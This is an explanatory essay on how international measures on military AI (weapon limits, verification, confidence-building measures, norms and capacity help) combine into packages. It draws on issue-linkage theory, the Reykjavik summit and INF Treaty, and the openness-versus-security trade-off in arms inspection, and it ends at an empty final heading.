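# Packages of International Measures on Military AI and How Their Parts Interact

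## What a package of measures on military AI consists of

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from ordering spare parts to choosing targets. Governments have argued over international rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and since 2023 they have paid growing attention to other military uses of AI. The measures proposed or adopted so far include limits on weapons, exchanges of information, declared principles and offers of help. Two or more such measures form a package when states negotiate them together, when the text of one refers to another, or when one cannot work without another. Each measure within a package is a component. A component's effect may depend heavily on the other components, which can help or hinder it. For example, a promise to notify neighbours of weapons tests may make a ban easier to check, but a weak declaration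 may remove the pressure to adopt one.

Unal and Richard (2024), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a paper for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, list military uses as different as logistics, cyber defence, crisis simulation and the early detection of troop movements. They also note that states have no agreed definition of AI. It would therefore be unclear exactly what a rule about AI in general covered. Many governments told the UN Secretary-General in 2025 that they would rather regulate particular applications than AI itself, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Three applications matter most for what follows.

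### Three uses that raise different problems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The main concerns, which are legal and humanitarian, are whether the weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian and who is responsible for the result when it cannot. States also disagree about the definition. Some, including India and Japan, want the term to cover only systems that identify, select and engage a target, because a looser wording might include guided missiles. Others, including Switzerland and the United Kingdom, reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues attribute these disagreements to states' interests in how much a future agreement would cover, which seems right because the definition would determine much of what the agreement limits.

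A decision-support system is software that analyses data or proposes targets and actions while a human formally decides. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, places such systems in a grey zone between weapons and ordinary civilian software and identifies three sources of risk. The first is the software itself, which may carry biases from its training data or lack any clear measure of success. The second is its users, who may accept its output without question (automation bias) or reject it merely because a machine produced it. The third is the environment, where enemies will try to deceive the software and other systems may interact with it in unforeseen ways. A rule that "a human must decide" does little to reduce the second risk, because an officer who approves every proposal in a few seconds still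 formally complies.

Nuclear command covers the systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack, decide on a response and transmit orders. A false alarm or a rushed judgement could lead to escalation, and a mistake could not be undone. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, will make any decision on nuclear use, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed a similar principle in 2024. Few states would need to join such an agreement, but outsiders would struggle to verify compliance.

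The three uses share technology. Similar image-recognition software could guide a drone that attacks by itself, propose targets to an officer, or help an early-warning centre interpret satellite pictures. A measure written for one use can therefore affect the others.

### Five kinds of component

A limit is a prohibition or restriction on having or using a weapon or function. The Anti-Personnel Mine Convention of 1997, for example, bars member states from using, producing or stockpiling such mines. For autonomous weapons, support is growing for a two-tier limit: a ban on systems that nobody could use in keeping with the laws of war, and requirements for all others. Limits can also apply earlier in the supply chain. Export controls on algorithms would be hard to enforce, so Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest controls on AI chips, chipmaking technology or cloud infrastructure.

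Verification is how states check that others are keeping an agreement. It is meant to ease the fear that a rival will gain by cheating. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched missiles being destroyed. Limits on autonomous weapons are harder to verify than the number of missiles, because an autonomous drone may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software.

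Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, advance notice of exercises and exchanges of information, make intentions clearer without limiting weapons. They are meant to keep one side from mistaking a test for an attack, or a malfunction for a deliberate act. Persi Paoli and colleagues think a fairly easy measure of this kind would be for each government to publish its rules on AI in military decision-making. Other governments could then see what a rival permits its officers to do, and those without rules could borrow from the text.

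A norm is a shared standard of behaviour. The term can include treaty prohibitions, but in the diplomacy of military AI it usually refers to declared standards without legal force. NATO members, for instance, have committed themselves to principles of responsible use that include reliability, traceability and the reduction of bias. Such principles guide officers and engineers where, according to *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025), formal law may not yet specify what to do.

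The last kind of component is help with national capacity. A state without enough lawyers, engineers or testing facilities may sign an agreement in good faith but fail to carry it out. When the Secretary-General asked for views on autonomous weapons in 2024, 73 states replied, compared with 31 when he asked about other military AI a year later. Bruun and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that governments have more capacity, or at least more developed positions, on autonomous weapons. Help can be as modest as the draft guidelines for writing a national defence AI strategy that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research issued in 2024. It can also decide whether a limit works. *The Interplay of International Regimes* (Stokke 2001), a study of how treaty systems affect one another, describes a plant in Murmansk that treats liquid radioactive waste. A Norwegian-Russian cooperation programme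 funded an expansion of the plant, which removed one of the obstacles to Russia carrying out a global ban on dumping such waste at sea.

National rules such as military doctrine, procurement contracts and testing requirements govern what soldiers and suppliers do every day, and Persi Paoli and Afina argue that researchers have neglected them. But a government can rewrite its own rules whenever it likes. These rules are part of a package only when states promise one another to adopt them, or when a state uses them to carry out an international commitment. For example, NATO's principle of reliability has practical effect once a defence ministry writes a test for reliability into a contract.

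### Three forms of package

States can combine these components in three ways. One is the single bargain, in which governments negotiate several matters at once and adopt the result as a whole. The standard example is the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which covers subjects including navigation, fishing and seabed mining. States that joined generally could not accept only the parts they liked. Gehring and Oberthür (2008), in *Interplay*, a survey of research on how international institutions influence one another, cite the convention as a case of "clustering", in which governments combine arrangements without a compelling practical need to. Stokke explains that they do this because a package deal can help negotiators overcome obstacles that would block agreement on any one subject.

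A framework works more slowly. States first agree on a general treaty, then add specific parts as agreement becomes possible. The European convention on air pollution, for example, acquired separate protocols on sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has the same structure, with a short general treaty and protocols on particular weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva and decide by consensus. In 2023 fourteen governments proposed a draft Protocol VI on autonomous weapons.

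The third form is the unplanned set, in which different groups of states create measures for different purposes, largely without reference to one another. The measures still affect each other, which scholars of environmental treaties call "overlap".

Most measures on military AI so far were not planned as a package. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions. Austria and a group of other states sponsored one on autonomous weapons, which passed by 164 votes to 6. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the other, on AI in the military domain, which passed by 167 to 5. The latter built on an earlier resolution that had asked for views on matters *other than* autonomous weapons, so the two tracks divide the field by subject, though no one negotiated them as a pair. Measures outside the UN include the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held since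 2023, the US-led Political Declaration of the same year, and a declaration on human control over weapons from a summit in Paris in February 2025. Each has its own sponsors and supporters. The measures between the United States and China add a bilateral track.

These tracks affect each other. In its resolution on autonomous weapons, the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to finish the draft elements of an agreement, and Bruun and colleagues observe that states held back in other forums while they waited for the result in Geneva. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the CCW's review conference of November 2026 gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty, amid American and Russian opposition. The existing framework therefore still lacks its AI component, and the other measures continue without it.

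### Four kinds of link

Whatever its form, a package holds together only through links between particular components. Most research on such links comes from environmental politics, where treaties multiplied early and began to interfere with each other. Gehring and Oberthür trace influence between institutions through knowledge, commitments, changes in behaviour and what the institutions are meant to protect. Stokke looks instead at changes in what actors stand to gain or lose, in their sense of what is proper, or in their knowledge and priorities. Both schemes mainly explain how institutions with separate origins affect each other. Negotiators of a package can also tie components together on purpose, and counting these deliberate ties, there are four links to look for.

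Two agreements are legally linked when a clause in one gives effect to the other or makes one depend on the other. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare is lawful. Persi Paoli and colleagues propose that states agree to count decision-support systems among the "means or methods of warfare". A short agreement on interpretation would then bring these systems under the existing duty of review. But it would apply only to states that are party to both the agreement and the protocol, and the United States, for one, has never ratified the protocol.

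In a bargaining link, the components depend on each other because governments traded one for another. For example, a state might accept a limit it dislikes in return for access to technology it wants. Diplomats call this issue linkage. The two measures need not be technically connected, so the link lasts only as long as both sides keep their commitments.

Components can also depend on one another for information. The convention on trade in endangered species restricts what may cross borders, but customs officers can enforce it only if their codes distinguish protected species from others. The World Customs Organization adapted its codes at the request of the convention's members. Stokke reports that, for a time, customs codes could not single out products containing the chemicals banned under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and that the trade restrictions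 worked less well as a result. In a military package, a state's declaration of how many systems it has deployed, and where, would give inspectors numbers and locations to check.

The last link between measures arises from how the regulated parties behave, and it requires no treaty clause or diplomacy. When the Montreal Protocol banned certain chemicals, some firms switched to substitutes that warmed the climate far more, which made the climate treaties' goals harder to achieve. A ban on autonomous weapons might similarly lead armed forces to invest in decision-support systems that require only nominal human approval at the end. This shift of effort from a restricted system to an unrestricted one is called displacement. The idea that it would happen with military AI is inferred from how industry behaved, and no one has yet measured it in armed forces.

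### What one component does to another

A link can produce four results. One component may support another, duplicate it, weaken it or block it altogether.

Support appears to be the most common kind of interaction, at least among environmental institutions. Gehring and Oberthür examined 163 cases in which one international or European institution affected another. Most produced a benefit, and only about a quarter did clear harm, usually as an unintended side effect. Benefits also attracted less attention than harm, and in about 30 per cent of the cases governments accepted the benefit but did nothing to increase it. Whether institutions help or harm each other depends largely on their aims. Institutions with the same aim but different tools tend to help each other. Governments around the North Sea, for example, reached political agreement on pollution at high-level conferences and then accepted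 identical obligations in binding law. Institutions that govern the same activity with different aims tend to conflict.

It is doubtful how far this applies to armed forces. Environmental treaties mostly serve compatible aims, and a government seldom benefits when its neighbour's air gets dirtier. Military rivals may want opposite things from the same measure. The 163 cases are good evidence that more agreements do not necessarily mean more conflict between them, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely such conflict is for military AI.

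Duplication and weakening are easier to see in research on domestic regulation. *Smart regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2017) sorts combinations of policy tools into those that work better together in any setting, those that work worse together in any setting, and those whose effect depends on circumstances. The American 33/50 programme encouraged firms to cut toxic emissions voluntarily while existing legal standards stayed in force. The pair worked because the law set a minimum for every firm and the programme encouraged willing firms to exceed it. If both had aimed at the same level, one would have been redundant at best. *Smart regulation* gives a carbon tax combined with an order to install a particular energy-saving technology as an example of a harmful pair. The tax is efficient because each firm can find its own cheapest way to cut emissions, and the order takes that choice away.

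Blocking occurs when one measure prevents another from being adopted or taking effect. For example, world trade rules forbid discrimination against imported goods, which made it harder for negotiators to put trade sanctions into environmental treaties. But blocking is rarely complete. By 2008, more than twenty environmental treaties contained trade measures, because negotiators had learned to word them to comply with the trade rules.

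The domestic cases involve a government that can enforce compliance, which has no counterpart between states. Gunningham and Sinclair describe the body that American nuclear operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident to police themselves. It relied on persuasion, peer pressure and shaming, but after five years without success against one group of laggards, it turned to the government regulator, which could close a plant. The soft measures worked because the regulator had that power. No authority has similar power over the major military powers, so the pressure to comply with a package on military AI has to come from the trades between its members, or from what each stands to lose if the others stop complying.

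Adding more measures does not necessarily improve a package. In *Designing Smart Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair warn against a "kitchen sink" approach that uses every available tool, because those who must comply have limited capacity, public money is limited, and some of the tools will work against each other. Sometimes one measure is enough. They give the example of a ban on making a highly toxic substance, which may prevent its use without any other measure.

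## Trading one measure for another in negotiations

Through issue linkage, a government may accept a measure that it would refuse if that measure were offered alone. The tactic is old, but scholars worked out much of its logic around 1980.

*An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) observes that in most well-known attempts at linkage, a country used its leverage in one field to extract concessions in another. It also draws attention to a second motive, mutual gain, since governments that value issues differently can both benefit from trading concessions. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) treats the agenda as something negotiators choose. Adding or removing an issue can create, enlarge, shrink or eliminate a zone of possible agreement, meaning a set of terms that every party prefers to no deal.

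### The arithmetic of a trade

Suppose state A leads in military AI, state B is catching up, and the two are discussing three measures. The points show what each measure is worth to each government compared with no agreement, after accounting for any worry about what the rival gains.

| Measure | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| X: advance notice of large tests of autonomous weapons | +5 | −2 |
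| Y: a cap on autonomous drones stationed near the other's territory | −3 | +4 |
| Z: a ban on selling autonomous weapons to other countries | +1 | −3 |
| X and Y together | +2 | +2 |
| X, Y and Z together | +3 | −1 |

A already publishes most of its test schedule, so X changes little for A and lets it learn about B's secretive programme. Y hurts A because A has more drones than B, while Z hurts B because B earns money from exports.

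B would reject X alone, and A would reject Y alone. Together, X and Y leave each side 2 points better off, so both sign. If A then insists on adding Z, B's total falls to −1 and B rejects the whole deal, including the cap it wanted. Of the seven possible deals, X with Y is the only one both sides would accept.

If the two sides can transfer points like money, A could give B 2 points in return for accepting Z, leaving each side with 1. Both would do better than with no deal but worse than with a deal that leaves out Z, because Z hurts B more than it helps A.

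Leverage differs from a trade because one side can agree and still end up worse off. Suppose A threatens to cut off chips that B already buys unless B accepts X. Losing the chips would be a loss of 6 to B, and accepting X a loss of 2, so B accepts and ends up 2 worse off than before the threat. B also has a reason to abandon X as soon as it can make its own chips.

These sums assume that a measure is worth the same whatever else is in the deal, and that its value does not change over time. Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, disputed the second assumption, arguing that new knowledge changes what governments want and which issues they regard as parts of one problem. This idea underlies a common distinction between tactical linkage, where only the bargain connects the issues, and substantive linkage, where the issues actually affect each other. Haas cites one scholar's view that the linkage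 in a UN programme covering many commodities was essentially tactical, since its purpose was to hold together a mixed coalition of developing countries. Ruggie (2005), in a retrospective on Haas's work, describes states as grouping issues into temporary bundles and regrouping them as they learn more. If experience showed that officers using decision-support systems made much the same errors as autonomous weapons, governments might come to treat the two as one subject, although the UN now handles them on separate tracks.

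### Why linkage fails

Each added measure has its own opponents. If each measure independently has an 80 per cent chance of getting past the ministries and legislators who could block it, a deal with three measures has a 51 per cent chance, and one with five has a 33 per cent chance. These estimates are too low for a well-chosen trade, because the second measure may win over people who disliked the first, but they are about right for measures that negotiators add only because someone asked for them. In a forum that works by consensus, such as the CCW, a single party that loses overall can block the whole deal.

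Linkage also takes time. Sebenius warned that extra issues bring complexity, unforeseen connections and a need for more information, and Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that early writers stressed these transaction costs. A measure that is ready to sign has to wait for the slowest one in the package. This delay matters more for AI than for, say, fishing rights, because a technical lead may shrink during the talks, which would change the values in the table.

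A third difficulty is that a state that tries to link issues may look weak as well as willing to compromise, which could encourage its rival to hold out for more. James Morrow made this argument in 1992. Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2010) summarises it, then presents a model in which negotiating over several issues makes communication easier.

In the model, one state makes demands, the other decides what to concede, and the first then decides whether to fight. When there is only one issue, verbal threats have no effect, because a state that would never fight has every reason to say that it would. With two issues, a state can admit that one matters less, which makes its claim about the other believable. In Trager's numerical example, the threatened state initially puts the chance that its rival would fight over the first issue at 60 per cent. If the rival says it would fight for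 the first issue but not the second, the threatened state becomes certain that it would fight for the first. If the rival says that both matter, the estimated chance that it would fight unless it got both rises from 36 to 69 per cent. The estimate stays below 100 per cent because states that would fight for neither issue make the same claim.

In Vienna in 1961, John F. Kennedy tried to make clear to Nikita Khrushchev that Berlin was different from Laos, telling him, "We are not now talking about Laos."

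Morrow and Trager may both be right, since a government can reveal that it is eager for a deal by proposing a swap and still show where it is firm by ranking its demands. Trager's model is about threats of war, but its last step can also represent refusing to sign an agreement. If the model carries over to military AI, a government that concedes a cap on drones will be more convincing when it says its early-warning software is non-negotiable than one that says everything is.

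### Evidence from European alliances

The effect of linkage is hard to test because archives preserve treaties better than failed talks, and a researcher who looks only at treaties cannot tell whether linkage produced them. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) therefore combines a database of concluded military alliances with failed alliance negotiations found in diplomatic histories. It covers 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945, each involving at least one European power. Of these, 181 produced an alliance and 127 did not.

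Poast counted a negotiation as linked if someone offered an economic benefit alongside the alliance. Trade and alliances make a good test because states usually negotiate them separately, so a deal that joins them probably does so on purpose. Only 20 of the 308 negotiations included such an offer, 12 of trade and 8 of aid. Some offers were crude. In 1877 the British prime minister, hoping for an alliance against Russia, asked Austria-Hungary "How much money do you want?", but the offer did not produce an alliance.

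In his dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, Poast estimates that an offer of trade cooperation raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points in negotiations between 1860 and 1945. He used matching, which pairs negotiations that included an offer with similar ones that did not and compares how often each group reached agreement. The estimate may be too high, since historians could have overlooked offers made in talks that failed. Allowing for such gaps, the effect was at most 23 points.

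The dissertation also examines whether linked deals lasted. It focuses on buffer states, which are risky allies because they lie between two rivals that recently fought a war. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than other buffer states, and their allies broke the terms less often.

For 1815 to 1859, the same method gives the opposite result, with trade offers lowering the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points. The sample is very small, but a plausible explanation is that free-trade agreements became an accepted tool of European diplomacy only after Britain and France signed one in 1860. Before then, many governments suspected that free trade mainly served Britain, so a trade offer may have made a deal less attractive to them.

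The study is good evidence that linkage can work on matters of national survival, and better evidence than the usual handful of anecdotes. But a dozen trade offers over 130 years are too few to support a reliable percentage, and matching cannot rule out that governments offered trade mainly to partners who were already inclined to agree. Future allies want to strengthen each other, whereas parties to arms control usually want to weaken each other. The study supports offering things the other side values, but its 36-point figure should not be carried over to negotiations between rivals over military AI.

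### Reykjavik and the treaty of 1987

The most instructive case in arms control is the Soviet-American bargaining over intermediate-range nuclear missiles. In January 1986 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The first stage would have removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe and halved both countries' strategic forces. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace the plan to the Soviet General Staff, whose planners hoped, among other things, to remove American Pershing II missiles from Europe while keeping the Soviet advantage in conventional forces.

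Ronald Reagan replied in February. According to the Nuclear Museum, he offered to eliminate intermediate-range forces within a few years but would not compromise on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. Gorbachev, frustrated, proposed a meeting.

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986 and came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. Gorbachev would agree only if the United States confined research on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to the laboratory for at least ten years. According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, the Soviet side worried that successful tests in space could lead to offensive weapons there, while Reagan believed that Congress would not fund a programme under such limits. Neither man gave way, and because the Soviet side had tied all the issues together, the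 summit also ended without a deal on intermediate-range missiles, where the two governments were already close.

Early in 1987 the Soviet leadership reconsidered. In Politburo minutes published by the National Security Archive, one speaker says the step most likely to impress world opinion would be to "untie the package". Yegor Ligachev argued that agreeing at once to cut medium-range missiles would win over the public without weakening Soviet defence, and Gorbachev agreed. On 28 February he announced that the Soviet Union would negotiate on these missiles separately. The United States presented a draft treaty on 4 March, and the Soviet Union its own on 27 April. In July Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide, without conditions.

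The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, fourteen months after Reykjavik, while SDI continued. The treaty eliminated a class of missiles, and the Office of the Historian's *Milestones*, a US State Department history, calls it the first to require the destruction of existing weapons rather than limit future ones.

This case seems to support subtracting an issue, but the earlier linkage may have helped to produce the later concessions. The offer to remove the missiles from Europe was part of the January package, which the National Security Archive (2016) credits with setting the stage for both the summit and the treaty. Reykjavik also left terms that negotiators could use. An American history of the talks, released by the CIA, describes the first phase of the round that began in April 1987 as "Implementing Reykjavik Accord". On Trager's logic,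 Gorbachev also learned from the refusal that Reagan, who had given up the abolition of nuclear weapons for the sake of SDI, would not trade SDI for anything less.

The reply is persuasive about the broad agenda, but much less persuasive about making agreement on the missiles depend on SDI. Discussing missiles, warheads and defences together got the leaders to negotiate and showed what each cared about. But Reagan had offered to eliminate intermediate-range forces in February 1986 while refusing to yield on SDI, so some version of the separate deal may have been available a year before Gorbachev took it. Savranskaya and Blanton describe the treaty as all that the Soviet side could salvage from the abolition proposal, which gives little reason to think that the package had worked as a clever opening bid.

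The United States also made no concession on missile defence in return for the change. Soviet leaders had instead revised their view of what the missiles were worth, much as Haas would have expected. Gorbachev told an interviewer in 2012 that deploying them had been a mistake because it allowed the United States to place Pershing IIs within five minutes' flight of Moscow (Gorbachev Foundation, 2012). Soviet military planners had been moving towards a similar view for years. Official doctrine called for advances of 150 kilometres a day, but internal studies in 1968 and 1972 found that troops on a nuclear battlefield could not manage even 50, and that most of them would die of radiation poisoning. Once the leadership saw its own missiles as a liability, it could accept what Savranskaya and Blanton call a "hugely unequal" treaty. Moscow no longer needed a concession in return for giving up the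 missiles, and its demand about SDI was only delaying a deal it wanted.

One case cannot show what would have happened if Gorbachev had offered the separate deal at Reykjavik. Both sides also faced other pressures, including the strain of military spending on the Soviet economy and the Iran-Contra scandal, which gave Reagan reason to want a success.

### Trades between leading and following powers

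*Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) describes what the major powers could bring to a bargain that includes AI. Russia and China have shown that they can expand their nuclear forces quickly, while the United States struggles to maintain its own. The United States has a marked advantage in making the advanced chips AI requires. Péczeli suggests that a state ahead in one area may have reason to negotiate if its rival has more capacity to build up, but does not propose trading chips for warheads.

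The leading power could conceivably relax some export controls in return for notice of weapons tests, visits by inspectors or a cap on nuclear forces. Disputes over trade and chips already run alongside the American-Chinese talks on AI. The difficulty is that the buyer could stop admitting inspectors at any time and still keep the chips it had received. The seller could reduce this risk by releasing chips in yearly instalments, each after a successful round of inspections, but that would give the buyer a strong reason to build its own chip factories in the meantime.

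Domestic politics would limit the offer as well. *Linkage Diplomacy*, a study of the 1902–1923 alliance between Britain and Japan, finds that governments prefer to make economic side payments when these do not harm the ruling party's key interests. Chip sales would please manufacturers but alarm anyone who regards the technical lead as a military asset. Péczeli is closer to the second group and discusses export controls as a way to delay rivals rather than as something to trade away.

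Russia has already proposed such a trade, with Vladimir Putin repeatedly demanding binding limits on missile defence as a precondition for further talks on nuclear reductions. This is close to Gorbachev's position at Reykjavik. Péczeli thinks the United States is unlikely to accept numerical limits on interceptors and points to a milder substitute from Linton Brooks, a former American nuclear official. Each side would declare the interceptors it plans to deploy over, say, the next ten years, update the declaration annually, and give perhaps three years' notice of any change. In the terms of the example, this keeps Z but makes it less demanding so that the other side can accept it. Péczeli concedes that it would not satisfy all of Russia's concerns.

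Smaller states would most likely trade their support for technical help. A government with few engineers might support limits on autonomous weapons in return for training or access to testing facilities, which a leading power could easily provide.

Péczeli's own proposal is broader and looser than any of these trades. The United States and its allies could draw up a suite of measures and invite Russia and China to join. States might choose among measures to reduce nuclear risk as they did at the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016, where each government signed only the commitments it liked, which diplomats called "gift baskets". This method avoids the Reykjavik problem because no measure has to wait for another, but it also gives up the benefit of linkage. In the invented example, A would choose only X and B only Y, so neither would have a partner.

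Even a well-balanced trade may be offered too early. Péczeli judges a joint agenda very unlikely to succeed while Russia and China believe they can outcompete the United States. If B expects to be strong enough in three years to obtain terms worth +3, it will refuse the +2 on offer today, even though the values of X and Y have not changed. Péczeli instead proposes that the United States and its allies first build lasting advantages and then negotiate from strength, but voters and legislators may not want to fund an advantage that their government intends to bargain away.

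## How limits depend on verification and openness

Most limits need to be paired with verification, which states can find harder to agree on than the limit itself. In *AI Verification* (2021), Matthew Mittelsteadt quotes a standard from Paul Nitze, a former American deputy secretary of defence, under which a state should be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the violator its benefit. Smaller violations may go undetected under this standard.

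Some limits do not rely on inspectors. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that, instead of inspections, the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions require only that members be open about destroying their stockpiles. The United States and the Soviet Union used their own intelligence to check compliance with the 1972 SALT I agreement, which set their first limits on long-range missiles.

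### The trade-off between openness and security

States seldom agree to limit arms, even though limits could save both sides a great deal of money. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments are deterred from allowing inspections because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. They think the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a government can dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect.

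In the model, one state may arm in secret while another watches, and a deal has to pass two tests. The first is that cheating must not be worthwhile. Suppose a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of producing a weapon within a year, and the watching state has a 50 per cent chance of noticing an attempt that has not yet succeeded. A finished weapon becomes known anyway, so the probability that the cheating is discovered within the year is 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.90, or 55 per cent. The state that might arm will comply if this probability, multiplied by what it would lose if the deal collapsed, is at least as large as the expected gain from the weapon minus the cost of the programme. Detection therefore does not have to be certain, but it has to be more likely when a state can arm quickly or when the weapon would be decisive.

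Under the second test, what the monitoring state learns must not give it such an advantage that it would rather attack, or start an arms race, than keep the deal. The first test sets the minimum openness and the second sets the maximum, so a deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If satellites and spies alone can provide the minimum, the two sides need no inspections and the maximum does not matter.

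In an invented example, limits save each side 10 points. Openness, t, runs from 0 for a closed state to 1 for a state where inspectors may go anywhere at any time, and each side loses 20t² points from exposed secrets. This loss rises faster than t because visits to declared sites reveal little, while the last places a state opens hold the most secrets.

| Limit | Openness needed | Cost to each side | Net gain |
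|---|---|---|---|
| Number of large drones | 0.6 | 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 | +2.8 |
| Software inside the drones | 0.8 | 20 × 0.64 = 12.8 | −2.8 |
| Software, with a protected inspection method | 0.8 | 15 × 0.64 = 9.6 | +0.4 |

Without the protected method, the most openness either side can accept is about 0.71, where the loss from openness reaches 10. The method raises this maximum to about 0.82. Better satellites would instead reduce the openness needed for the software limit. If it fell from 0.8 to 0.7, the loss would be 9.8 and a deal would just be possible even without the protected method.

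The two sides may also have different amounts to hide. If one of them loses 30t² rather than 20t², it loses 10.8 under the limit on drone numbers, more than it gains, so it refuses. The other side, which is 2.8 ahead, could offer a concession worth 1 point elsewhere in the package, leaving both slightly better off. Issue linkage can make inspections acceptable, but only up to a point. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the danger is that the watching state will break the deal to exploit what it has seen, and every concession it makes gives it less reason to keep the deal.

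### Evidence from three periods

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. American intelligence could not provide it. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and other work came to light only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors could have provided the proof, but they needed access to Saddam's palaces and his Special Security Office, which both concealed weapons work and protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and Washington was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to these sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

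Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have opened up to inspectors and the 2003 war would not have happened. Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings support their account of his motives. Their claim about the war is less certain, since a government already trying to remove him might not have been satisfied with a clean report.

The period between the world wars offers a neater comparison, because the same governments succeeded in limiting large warships but failed to limit aircraft and armies. The Washington and London naval treaties limited warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. Aircraft and armies were harder to monitor, because civil aircraft factories could switch to bombers and conscription gave a country trained reserves that no one could easily count. Inspections might have worked,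 as the Allies had shown when they supervised German disarmament after 1919. But Britain refused them, partly because they would have revealed how far its military stocks had run down, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to satellites, which could by then count missile silos. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to count because they travelled on mobile launchers. In the first round of talks on these missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself because Soviet inspectors might learn about American radar and stealth technology.

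To reach the 1987 treaty, negotiators had to make inspection safer as well as overcome the linkage to missile defence that sank the Reykjavik summit. The United States proposed close monitoring of a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), inspectors also had a neutron detector that could distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. These devices served the same purpose as the protected method in the invented example. Soviet leaders also came to think that openness would do less harm, partly because they stopped trusting the estimates of their generals, who they believed opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

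The arms races in these three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this does not show that the trade-off caused that spending. AMC Insights (2026) scored past agreements by how intensively they provided for verification. START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, scored highest at 58.7, followed by its successor New START at 56.8, the intermediate-range treaty at 53.7 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran at 48.8. The scores followed political conditions, especially symmetry between the parties, more closely than they followed the danger of the weapons. This is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's theory, since two similar powers have more equal secrets to lose, but it would also be expected if political will were the main influence on verification.

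### Why AI is harder to check than warships

Research on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, identifies two properties that affect the trade-off. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military use from civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors need more access to verify compliance. The second is how deeply the technology is built into the other activities of the armed forces and the wider economy. If it is widely integrated, inspectors who examine it also see a good deal that the agreement does not cover, which reduces the access states will accept.

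Nuclear technology and warships each have only one of these two problems. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but it is separate from most other military activity, so governments have been willing to let inspectors in. Navies and shipyards hold many secrets, but a battleship does not look like a cargo ship, and other governments could count battleships without going inside.

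Both problems arose for satellites within about a decade. When the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, satellites were few and specialised, and the treaty could work without inspecting them. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armed forces relied on satellites for navigation and intelligence. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove that it was harmless.

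Limits on most military AI are hard to verify. The software that lets a drone recognise a lorry may be nearly the same in a delivery company and an army, and an inspector who reads the army's version may learn how to deceive other weapons that use it. Software for nuclear early warning should be easier to isolate for inspection because it is kept in a few places and does one job, but those places are among the most secret a state has.

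### What inspectors could check

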